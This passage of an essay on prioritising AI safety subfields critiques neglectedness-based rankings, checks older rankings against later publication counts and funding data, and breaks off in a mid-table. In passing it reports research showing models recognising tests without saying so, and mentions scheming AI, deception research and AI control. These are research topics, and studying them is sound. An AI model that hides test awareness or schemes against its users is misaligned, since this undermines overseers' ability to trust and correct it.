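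This error often shows in the written reasons. An analyst who cites "hardly anyone works on this" for more than one factor has probably counted it more than once. To correct this, the analyst can estimate each factor as if the others were equal. For importance, this means estimating how much good a solution would do compared with solving other equally neglected problems. For tractability, it means estimating how fast the work would progress if it had as many people as the other subfields. The analyst has to do this for every subfield, or the correction will favour some of them.

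Benefits that could fit under more than one factor are especially easy to count twice. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions the value of learning how promising an unexplored problem is as a reason to favour neglected problems, but also suggests including this value under importance. Either is defensible, but a funder who credits a new subfield under both factors counts the same benefit twice.

A related mistake is to give every project the importance of the whole problem. When the charity GiveDirectly was still testing and popularising the idea of giving cash to very poor people, a grant to it could affect how others helped one or two billion people. Now that most people in the field know the arguments, a further grant mainly helps those who receive the cash. Similarly, inventing a test for deception might help with every later model, whereas running an existing test again helps with only one.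 Ranking both projects by the total harm from deception would greatly overvalue the second.

### Factors that rise and fall together

Multiplying an average importance by an average tractability gives the right expected value only if the two are uncorrelated. In AI safety they often aren't, because both depend on how powerful AI becomes and how people react to it.

Suppose the averages for interpretability come from two equally likely futures. In one, advanced models hide their reasoning, a full solution would remove 18% of all AI risk, and doubling the staff would solve 1% of the problem. In the other, models remain easy to read, a full solution would remove 2% of the risk, and doubling the staff would solve 9% of the problem. The averages are still 10% and 5%, and their product is 0.5%. But the product in each future is 0.18%, so the expected value is also 0.18%, and the score falls from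 2.0 to 0.7.

For governance, the correlation might go the other way. If a serious accident makes the dangers of AI obvious, good laws could be worth 35% of all AI risk, and doubling the staff could achieve 7% of what is needed. Without an accident, the figures might be 5% and 1%. These also average to the 20% and 4% in the original ranking, but the expected product is 1.25% instead of 0.8%, which raises the score from 1.6 to 2.5. Governance now ranks far above interpretability.

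A warning sign is a list of inputs with separate averages and no mention of the conditions that would change several of them at once. The analyst can avoid the problem by describing a few futures, multiplying the factors within each, and only then averaging. When even the direction of the correlation is unclear, the standard deviations set a limit on the error:

expected product = product of the averages ± at most the product of the standard deviations

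In the interpretability example, the standard deviations are 8 and 4 percentage points, and their product is 0.32%. The expected product therefore lies between 0.18% and 0.82%, which gives a score between 0.7 and 3.3. The error has no general limit, since it grows with the uncertainty in the factors.

Averaging headcounts causes a similar problem. If a subfield is equally likely to have 100 or 400 people, the average is 250, but the average of 1/100 and 1/400 is 1/160. Using 160 instead of 250 as the headcount raises interpretability's score from 2.0 to 3.1.

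The factors can also be correlated across subfields, since other funders tend to favour important or tractable work, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues. A large neglectedness advantage is therefore less reliable when importance and tractability are only default values.

### Numbers that only restate an opinion

Small biases multiply too. Suppose an enthusiast for governance raises the estimates of its importance from 20% to 30% and its tractability from 4% to 6%, and reduces its headcount from 500 to about 333 by leaving out people whose work seems marginal. None of these changes looks unreasonable, but together they raise governance's score from 1.6 to 5.4 and move it from last place to second. Field-building stays just ahead because some of its trainees go into governance, which raises its own score to 5.7.

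Some critics call this kind of result "conclusion-laundering", because the author's opinion goes in as rough guesses and comes out looking like a finding. The author may not notice, since someone who likes a subfield tends to guess generously about every part of it. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the product of the three factors equals expected value only under idealised definitions, which probably don't describe how people typically apply them. Multiplying general impressions of "importance" and "tractability" only produces another general impression.

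Readers should be suspicious when the inputs have no sources and the result matches what the author already believed. They can ask the author which result would have been surprising. Authors can guard against this bias by writing down every input before calculating any score, or by asking different people to estimate each factor without seeing the other estimates. They can also test a whole outlook by changing every input it affects. For example, someone who expects very powerful AI within three years might lower the tractability of slow research, the importance of laws that take five years to pass, and the number of years trainees will work. Changing only one of these inputs would hide how much the ranking depends on that expectation.

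Decimal places add to the false impression of precision. The scores for evaluations (4.0) and field-building (3.8) differ by 5%, while the inputs could be wrong by several hundred per cent. Rounded to whole numbers, the four scores are 4, 4, 2 and 2, which more fairly summarizes what the analyst knows.

Very large gaps between scores also deserve some scepticism. By 80,000 Hours' scores, work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true differences are that large. An extremely high score may come from an unnoticed mistake, and work that seems unimportant sometimes proves useful in unexpected ways.

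### What coarse scores lose

Some rankings rate each factor with one to three dots or a score out of ten. These ratings are quick to produce and easy to read, but two subfields with the same rating can differ more than two with different ratings.

Suppose each factor varies a hundredfold across subfields, and the dots divide that range into three equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Each dot then covers a 4.6-fold range. Two subfields with the same dots on all three factors could differ in marginal value by a factor of up to 4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6, or about 100. Ten steps would reduce this to about 4, provided scorers can tell ten levels apart.

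Multiplying dots can also put subfields in the wrong order. Suppose the true value of each factor ranges from 1 to 100. A subfield with values of 100, 1 and 1 gets three dots, one dot and one dot, for a product of 3. Another with values of 5, 5 and 1 gets two, two and one, for a product of 4. The second subfield ranks higher by dots, but the true products are 100 and 25, so the first is four times as good.

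Krisper gives a similar example from engineering, in which a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On a typical pair of four-point scales, the car scores 2 for the size of each leak and 3 for frequency, a product of 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, a product of 4. The car therefore ranks higher, even though it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, which understates how misleading the scores are.

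Logarithmic scores are much better, but rounding them can still change a close ranking. The table converts the original inputs to the 80,000 Hours scales, assuming a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. The whole-number scores are in brackets.

| Subfield | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 13.6 (14) | 6.0 (6) | 7.6 (8) | 27.2 (28) |
| Interpretability | 14.0 (14) | 5.4 (5) | 7.2 (7) | 26.6 (26) |
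| Governance | 14.6 (15) | 5.2 (5) | 6.6 (7) | 26.4 (27) |

Rounding each factor puts governance ahead of interpretability. It also widens the gap between evaluations and interpretability from 0.6 points to 2, which turns a twofold advantage into a tenfold one. Before rounding, the three totals are within one point of each other, and 80,000 Hours treats even a three-point gap as close.

Coarse scores are enough to sort a long list into work that clearly deserves more study and work that clearly doesn't, but an analyst needs the underlying numbers to choose between two subfields near the top. An author who publishes only dots should at least state the range each dot covers.

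### A checklist for judging a ranking

- Do all three factors describe the same problem, or has the author combined the importance of a broad goal with the headcount of a narrow method?
- Does the author multiply quantities or add logarithms, and say what each number measures?
- Does any single fact appear in the case for more than one factor?
- Which future events would change two factors at once, and has the author multiplied within each future before averaging?
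- How wrong would one input have to be to swap the top two places? If the answer is a factor of two or less, treat them as tied.
- Does the top place depend on a tiny headcount? If so, check whether it survives when returns follow an S-shaped curve.
- Does the ranking follow its own rules? O'Brien and colleagues say that their list of 15 promising sub-areas includes only those averaging at least 4 on both ratings, yet two of the 15 average 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability.
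- Would the author have published the opposite order?

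## Testing old rankings against what happened

A ranking can be wrong even if its method passes every check. Two early rankings are now old enough to compare with later events. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) and forecast how neglected each would be in 2030. Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks (2022) gave twelve problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Both rankings include written reasons, so readers can check whether a forecast came true and why.

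### Critch's scores

Critch's "helpfulness" score is his estimate of how helpful further work in an area would be for preventing AI disasters as bad as human extinction. The table shows six of the ten areas, with all scores out of ten. Preference learning teaches AI systems what people want, and accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do.

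| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) | Reason for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Companies will need to understand their own systems to develop products |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | The public is losing faith in opaque systems and the companies behind them |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | The area already attracts a lot of excitement |
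| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | Academic work has hardly grown and probably won't |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Advertisers depend on it |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Companies can't sell AI products without it |

Critch scored neglect but not tractability. He defined neglect as how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so a crowded area can still be neglected if its researchers have achieved little. He forecast a neglect score of 3 in 2030 for human-robot interaction, which he wanted most AI researchers to take up, but said he would have given it a 2 based on the area's size alone.

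The helpfulness scores depend on Critch's view that technical research would help mainly by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on how AI companies behave. A company can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but that is harder to do if the methods already exist. Interpretability and accountability scored well because they would make such demands easier to meet. Robustness and preference learning scored badly because Critch thought progress in them would mostly bring products to market sooner.

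The 3 for agent foundations is a compromise between large possible benefits and large possible harms. Critch expected people to hand over huge numbers of decisions to AI systems. For a million independent decisions to have even a 55% chance of all avoiding disaster, each must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. A better theory of decision-making might help achieve this, but it could also help someone manipulate the public or build a powerful system with the wrong goals. This explanation surprised one reviewer of the essay, because in the table such an area looks the same as one that would achieve little.

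### Woodside and Hendrycks's dots

Woodside and Hendrycks listed only problems that suit machine-learning experiments and on which researchers can make progress without making AI more capable in general. Five of the twelve problems appear below.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (training models not to gain more power than they need) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Such models would be easier to shut down; a handful of people work on it; many easy projects remain, but they rely on an underdeveloped part of machine learning |
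| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Honesty would make deception far harder; the area is new; early research shows some progress |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Safe systems must be highly reliable; many people work on it; progress is slow but projects are ready to start |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | It would keep powerful systems from reckless people, who might build their own anyway; security researchers lack computing power; it may need no new fundamental research |
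| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | People could control models they understood; it has ample funding and a large community; it has repeatedly missed its own goals |

They also predicted that the neglectedness of honest AI would "probably decrease soon", because they thought machine-learning researchers would easily accept the idea that a model's outputs should match what it holds to be true.

Woodside and Hendrycks didn't combine their dot ratings into one score. Multiplying them gives 18 for power-averseness, honest AI and cyberdefence, 6 for adversarial robustness and 3 for transparency, the lowest of the twelve areas. Yet less than two years earlier, Critch had given interpretability, largely the same area as transparency, the joint highest score for helpfulness and recommended it as a career move. All three considered understanding models important. Their views on neglect differ partly because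 Critch compared progress with need, while Woodside and Hendrycks looked at people and money, including tens of millions of dollars from the US military research agency DARPA. The rest of the difference between the rankings comes from tractability, which only Woodside and Hendrycks scored.

### Which areas filled up

Critch's forecast for interpretability came true if we judge by the number of papers. Silva found 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The number on interpreting and understanding models rose from about 19 to 417, a 22-fold increase, although their share fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Crowding depends on the number of papers rather than their share, since a newcomer competes with all the existing work.

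Agent foundations stayed small, as Critch expected. Its share of papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the total grew so much that the number of agent foundations papers rose from six to about eight. Conference papers are a poor measure of this area, though. Critch estimated that half of its progress came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later moved away from technical research. By headcount, agent foundations may therefore have become more neglected, whereas Critch had forecast that it would become slightly less so.

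There is less evidence on accountability. Silva counted 194 papers on accountability and transparency from 2020 to 2025 and another 178 on auditing, compared with 1,778 on fairness and discrimination. Accountability is still a much smaller area than fairness, as Critch forecast. He also expected accountability to become less neglected faster than fairness would, but totals for the whole period can't show whether it did.

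Preference learning became very crowded. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted conference papers and found that alignment training, the nearest equivalent to preference learning, was the second-largest subdomain. Companies also used training on human feedback to turn language models into products. The same count found only nine papers on AI control and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw in order to study it. Neither area has an obvious commercial use, which fits Critch's reasoning, but the counts may also be low because both areas are young and their researchers often publish outside conferences.

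Research on honest AI has grown, as Woodside and Hendrycks forecast, but the area is still small. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 34 papers on scheming and deception, an area that has grown from essentially nothing since 2022. They made up 1.5% of all the safety papers. The share for honesty research may be higher, because Woodside and Hendrycks included work that looks for a model's beliefs in its internal activity, and a classifier would probably label much of that work as interpretability.

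Their low neglectedness rating for adversarial robustness, one dot, also looks right, but they added that few people studied the robustness of large systems because academics lacked the computing power. Attacks on language models have since become a major topic. Silva counted 422 papers on red-teaming, compared with 127 on adversarial robustness. A newcomer in 2022 who skipped the whole area because of that rating could have missed the research on large systems just before it grew.

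These successes deserve only moderate credit. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold in five years, so almost anyone who predicted that a safety area would become less neglected was likely to be right. Interpretability's growth was especially easy to predict. Nine months before Critch's essay, *AI safety* (2020), a study of publication trends, had already found that interpretability and explainable AI together were the field's largest source of growth. The forecast that agent foundations would stay small was more impressive because it went against the general trend, though someone who assumed that small areas stay small would have made it too.

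A correct forecast also doesn't prove that the reason behind it was correct. Critch expected companies to pay for interpretability because it would speed up their development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a different commercial motive: customers can't use opaque systems for some financial and safety-critical work, and the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions. Much of the growth also came from universities, and Anthropic's researchers give safety as a reason for their work. Commercial demand probably contributed, but the paper counts don't show how much.

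It is too early to judge the forecast for interpretability by Critch's own definition of neglect. A score of 2 in 2030 would mean that technical progress had almost caught up with the need. Hundreds of people have joined the area, but Google DeepMind's disappointment with complete reverse-engineering suggests that progress has lagged well behind the growth in the number of people.

### Whether interpretability was intractable

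The 2022 ranking's boldest judgment was to give transparency only one dot for tractability. Hendrycks still held this view of mechanistic interpretability in 2025. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, described the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent" and recommended cutting its resources.

They based this partly on the failure of several promising methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so they could not be showing what the model had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter language model performed one task. The components the team found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts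 of the model must have been involved.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the goal may be impossible. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can only grasp a short explanation. Shortening the explanation means leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against seeking a complete explanation that a person can grasp, but a weaker one against building a tool that answers a single question, such as whether a model detects that it is being tested.

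Other evidence suggests that one dot was too low for the area as a whole. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated interpretability about average for tractability. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were increasing quickly, even though outsiders often dismissed the work. Despite its disappointment, Google DeepMind found that the skills of mechanistic interpretability researchers transferred well to important and neglected problems outside their original programme. So training people to attempt complete reverse-engineering may not have been wasted, even if the goal is intractable.

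Woodside and Hendrycks complained that transparency researchers had tried and failed to find special behaviour that someone else had hidden in a model. Researchers have since used Claude models' internal activity to show that the models sometimes recognised they were being tested without mentioning it. Nobody had planted that behaviour, so the task isn't quite the same, but this is the kind of discovery that Woodside and Hendrycks said the area had not produced.

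Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour one way of looking inside models, "representation engineering", which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. Hendrycks helped to develop the approach, so their preference isn't impartial. But it fits the 2022 definition of transparency, which covered any method of making models more understandable. If it works as well as they say, "transparency" combined an intractable approach with a tractable one, and a single dot could not describe both.

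Some of the other tractability ratings are out of date. Power-averseness lost a dot because studying it requires systems that make long sequences of decisions, which machine learning did poorly at the time. Cooperative AI, which tries to help AI systems work with people and with each other, got only one dot for a similar reason. AI agents built on language models now carry out long tasks, so researchers have systems to experiment on, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 45 papers on multi-agent safety. Neither conference count has a category for power-averseness or cyberdefence, so they can't show how those areas developed. The low scores for security in the 2025 survey don't contradict the three dots for cyberdefence, because the survey was mainly about protecting AI models, while Woodside and Hendrycks meant using AI to protect other software.

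### Areas missing from both lists

Neither of the older rankings had an entry for dangerous-capability evaluations, AI control or field-building. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that more than 100 full-time equivalents were working on evaluating what models can do by the end of that year. Dangerous-capability evaluations took several of the top places in the 2025 survey.

Scope partly explains this. Critch covered only areas where groups of people were already working and publishing results, and Woodside and Hendrycks said their list was incomplete. But readers tend to treat the top of a list as the best option available, and a list limited to established areas leaves out those with the fewest people. Those areas can have the highest marginal value under the three-factor equation.

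Critch came closer to predicting evaluations in his reasoning than in his list. He pointed out that a drug company needs permission to create synthetic viruses, has to follow standard safety procedures and must accept outside audits, while an AI company could experiment privately with almost no such rules. A reader who asked what an auditor would need at an AI company might well have thought of tests for dangerous abilities. The reasons behind an old ranking can be more useful than its scores, because readers can apply them to areas that did not exist at the time.

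### Why importance is harder to check

Nobody can count the disasters that interpretability or accountability research has prevented, so the helpfulness and importance scores remain almost untested. Events since 2020 are often consistent with both sides of a disagreement.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed Critch's score of 1 for robustness. He argued that if companies release a product once its combined reliability and speed are good enough, better robustness research would lead them to release more reliable products. Critch replied that companies wait for a particular level of reliability, so the research would mainly lead them to release products sooner. Companies have since released many AI products quickly, and some are more reliable than earlier ones. This doesn't settle the argument, because we don't know what the companies would have released, and when, without the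 research.

Later events provide some evidence about Critch's theory of regulation. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, replied in 2020 that governments could regulate AI companies without waiting for technical advances. Regulators already required makers of medical equipment to document their development and testing, and could keep a product off the market if the records weren't good enough. California's SB 53 is closer to Holtman's model because it requires publication and reporting. However, a law limiting dangerous abilities would need reliable tests for them, so Critch's theory may hold for stricter rules.

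Critch has since moved further from the areas in the table. In replies to readers, he said that his largest single source of concern had shifted from individual AI systems with the wrong goals to problems such as competition and instability among many systems and institutions. Critch's *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) explains his move into health technology, which was not among the ten areas. He aims to preserve industries that care for people, so that some businesses keep a commercial interest in policies that keep humans alive and well. The move suggests that the best option he saw for his own work was no longer on the list, though it does not amount to withdrawing the 2020 scores.

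Two rankings are also a very small sample. We can still read them partly because their authors were prominent and explained themselves well, so they may be better than most rankings from those years. The rankings weren't independent, since their authors wrote for overlapping communities and drew on much of the same research.

### Rankings that change their own result

People act on rankings, which makes it harder to learn from them afterwards. When Critch predicted that academic work on agent foundations would hardly grow, he added that "perhaps posts like this might change that default". Some readers did use the essay to choose their work. Commenting on a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate looking for an AI safety thesis topic called it "super helpful". On the original page, a researcher who had just recommended interpretability to a friend planning a PhD said he would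 now send the friend to the essay instead.

Scoring a subfield as highly neglected can attract people to it, which makes it less neglected. Suppose a subfield of 20 people has a score of 3, its nearest rival has a score of 2, and returns are logarithmic. If ten readers join the first subfield, its score falls to 3 × 20 ÷ 30, or 2, the same as its rival's. If 30 join, it falls to 1.2, and the later arrivals would have done more good in the rival subfield. Someone checking the ranking afterward might conclude that it had misjudged how neglected the subfield was, even though it was right at the time. In a subfield of 250 people, ten newcomers would lower the score by only 4%.

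A low tractability score can be self-fulfilling. If funders follow Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice and cut their support for mechanistic interpretability, the field will produce fewer results, and its critics will seem right. Progress per doubling of effort would be a fairer test than the total number of results.

Neither old ranking seems to have had a large effect of this kind. Agent foundations still had only about eight conference papers in 2025, despite Critch's hint. Interpretability probably grew too broadly for one essay to explain. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 did in 2026.

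A large funder's ranking would be more likely to affect the outcome it predicts, because the funder can pay for the growth it expects. The funder could make two forecasts for each subfield, one assuming it follows its ranking and one assuming it doesn't. Researchers could also ask newcomers why they chose their area. If most mention the ranking, the area's growth is better evidence of the ranking's influence than of its author's foresight.

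## Revising a ranking as money, people and AI labour arrive

AI safety is growing so fast that most rankings would soon go out of date even if nobody acted on them. McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Donations have since grown even faster, and AI systems now do some of the research.

### How quickly a neglectedness estimate ages

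If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort halves the neglectedness term. If effort grows at a rate of g a year, it doubles every ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + g) years. In the curve McAleese fitted to 2010–2025, the technical workforce grows 21% a year, which halves the term every 3.6 years. At 30% a year, halving would take 2.6 years.

Between McAleese's 2022 and 2025 estimates, technical staff rose from about 300 to 600, or 26% a year, while non-technical staff rose from about 100 to 500, or 71% a year. A more complete count may explain part of the increase. If the estimates are taken at face value, non-technical work was three times as neglected as technical work in 2022 but only 1.2 times as neglected in 2025. Someone who chose policy work in 2022 only because fewer people worked on it would have lost most of that reason by 2025.

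The number of safety papers has grown faster than the number of people working on safety. In the count of papers at three machine-learning conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% so far in 2026. The total number of safety papers since 2019 rose from 585 at the end of 2024 to 2,328 after the second of 2026's three conferences. If accumulated papers are the right measure of effort, the neglectedness term fell to about a quarter of its value in under two years.

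Forecasting this growth is possible but imprecise. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 he later counted.

### Where the new money is going

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026, though many of its figures are best guesses.

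| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Priorities within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Broad, including technical research, policy and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors; has funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people |
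| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Restrictions on AI, and examples of its positive use |

Annual funding, including from smaller funders, has risen from roughly $550 million to $1.8 billion in a year, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. By this measure, neglectedness has fallen by about two-thirds.

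The totals aren't divided by subfield, so the largest grants are the best guide to which subfields funders favour. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a pioneer of AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. None of the large grants in the announcement is for interpretability, which companies already pay for.

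A single grant can overturn a neglectedness estimate. McAleese counted 11 FTEs in AI control, ten of them at Redwood. At the $300,000 per person assumed earlier, $35 million a year would pay for about 117 people. The increase in staff will be smaller than that, because Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and salaries, and because the original count missed many control researchers. Even so, an analyst who still uses McAleese's 2025 count could overstate the neglect of AI control severalfold.

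Government programmes are now small beside the largest private grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But it is an important source of funding for theory. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists game theory, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields the Alignment Project covers.

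### Promised money and spent money

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. 80,000 Hours cites a widely shared estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give a total of $37–100 billion a year once both companies are public. That total covers all causes, but if only 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would add about $1.9 billion a year and double the field's present funding.

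An analyst shouldn't yet count donations expected from the AI companies' listings as effort. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges, and that the shares fell below the listing price within a week. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not list until it can make confident safety claims about its models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive had forecast about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, but *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that the forecast depends on both companies' listings.

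A foundation's spending can lag far behind its wealth. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 but made only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It now expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year, according to its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, but that sum also has to cover life sciences, jobs and community programmes.

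The shortage of grantmakers also slows spending. A managing director at Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year. A pledge should therefore count only toward forecasts of future effort until it is spent on salaries and computing, when it can be added to the current value of R.

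### Comparing safety effort with capabilities effort

Research on making AI more capable is growing too, so an analyst could measure neglectedness by the ratio of safety effort to capabilities effort rather than by safety effort alone. The choice affects how fast safety research appears to be growing. Safety papers at the three conferences increased more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, but their share of all papers increased only about 25-fold because the conferences also grew.

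The case for the ratio is that the safety problem keeps growing, because new abilities create new ways for a model to fail and make some earlier safety results obsolete. If a field doubles in size while its problem quadruples, it is falling behind, but its headcount alone makes it look less in need of help.

Falling behind capabilities doesn't by itself make the next safety researcher more useful. Suppose the share of the problem solved is S = k × ln(R/C) plus a constant, where R is safety effort and C is capabilities effort. One more safety researcher then adds about k/R, whatever C is, so doubling C makes the world less safe without changing what each new researcher achieves. The ratio therefore helps to answer how much society should spend on AI safety in total, but R is the better guide to the value of one more person.

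Growth in capabilities usually doesn't change how subfields rank, because all of them face the same growth. The exception is work that people must repeat for each new model. If the number of models that need testing doubles while evaluations staff grow by 30%, the effort per model falls by 35%, so evaluations become more neglected even though more people work on them.

### Whether early work is worth more

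A forecast of future effort can change the value of work done today. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity project, argued that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor supports, the donor's dollars are worth more now than later. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the discussion this started among effective altruists.

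The argument works best where each year's effort produces a separate benefit. If annual spending on testing new models is about to triple and returns are logarithmic, a dollar spent this year does three times as much good as one spent next year.

When research results last, neglectedness depends on the total effort that will have gone into the question by the time the answer is needed, so a subfield that is about to grow quickly is less neglected than it looks. Suppose 50 people work on a question today and 500 will work on it in two years. The larger group could repeat the smaller group's whole year of work in about five weeks. If nobody needs the answer before then, this year's work only brings it forward by those five weeks.

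Early work can still be worth more if it helps people use the later money. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources they receive today are worth more than those arriving in two years. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. A grantmaker thinks their new organisation would probably not have received its seed grant if the funder had moved more slowly.

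But money can also come too early. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2025 there were more high-quality applications than the fund could support. Although the field was less crowded in 2021, an extra dollar given through that process may have achieved less then because there were too few good projects to fund.

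The forecast money may also never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter consulted an AI model, which estimated a 10% chance, and the commenter would have guessed higher. Suppose a subfield has a 90% chance of growing to 500 people and a 10% chance of staying at 50. The expected value of the next person is then k × (0.9/500 + 0.1/50), or 0.0038k, almost twice the 0.002k it would be if the growth were certain. Another commenter replied that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly, in which case this upward correction should be smaller.

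### When several funders follow one ranking

Funders overshoot when each responds to the same gap without allowing for the others. Suppose two equally tractable subfields receive $10 million each, and the first is 1.5 times as important. Five funders, each with $10 million to give, read the same ranking and give it all to the first. The first now has $60 million and the second still has $10 million, so the next dollar would do four times as much good in the second.

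With logarithmic returns, the best way to divide a total budget is in proportion to importance times tractability, which here means $42 million and $28 million. The five funders' uncoordinated grants still achieve about 84% of the improvement that this division would bring, because money in a crowded subfield does some good.

Overshooting in politics can be much worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich AI company employees to find only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, most with similar tactics. If too much money flows through them too visibly, it could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. Another dollar would then do more harm than good. Leicht recommends building a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

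Funders can limit overshooting by sharing their plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grantmaking.ai, a public database where donors can share evaluations and coordinate funding. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are running a joint call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), with about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. In the example above, the five funders could also reach the best division without sharing plans if each gave $6.4 million to the first subfield and $3.6 million to the second. Splitting a budget this way is a sensible default for a funder who expects others to read the same evidence but doesn't know their plans.

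When funders coordinate by sharing evaluations, they can also share mistakes, and an area that they all wrongly reject gets nothing. Dependence on one source of wealth may have a similar effect. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing future funding or jobs. The newsletter exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's sole funder, because Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the concern has some basis. Work that holds AI companies to account could therefore stay neglected even as total funding rises sharply.

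### Which research AI can speed up

AI labour also complicates the count of effort. If AI agents raise everyone's output equally, including a newcomer's, the next person still adds the same percentage. But if a subfield of 100 people buys AI labour equal to the work of 300 more, and the amount of that labour doesn't depend on the number of humans, a newcomer adds only 0.25% to the total instead of 1%. Such purchases may become common. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises for someone to obtain model access and computing power for the people the foundation funds.

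AI will probably not speed up every subfield equally. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026) scores five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research to forecast the order in which AI will make them ten times faster. Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, and a higher score always means that AI can help more. The weights are in brackets:

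- how easily people can check whether the work succeeded (2.5)
- how far progress depends on labour rather than computing power (2.5)
- how much of the work is routine engineering rather than new insight (1.5)
- how short the tasks are (1.0)
- how much AI companies would gain from automating the area (0.5)
- how little a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its users, could damage the research (0.4)
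- how much data exists for training AI on the work (0.2)

The table shows the weighted averages and the two factors with the most weight.

| Research area | Ease of checking | Dependence on labour | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | **5.21** |
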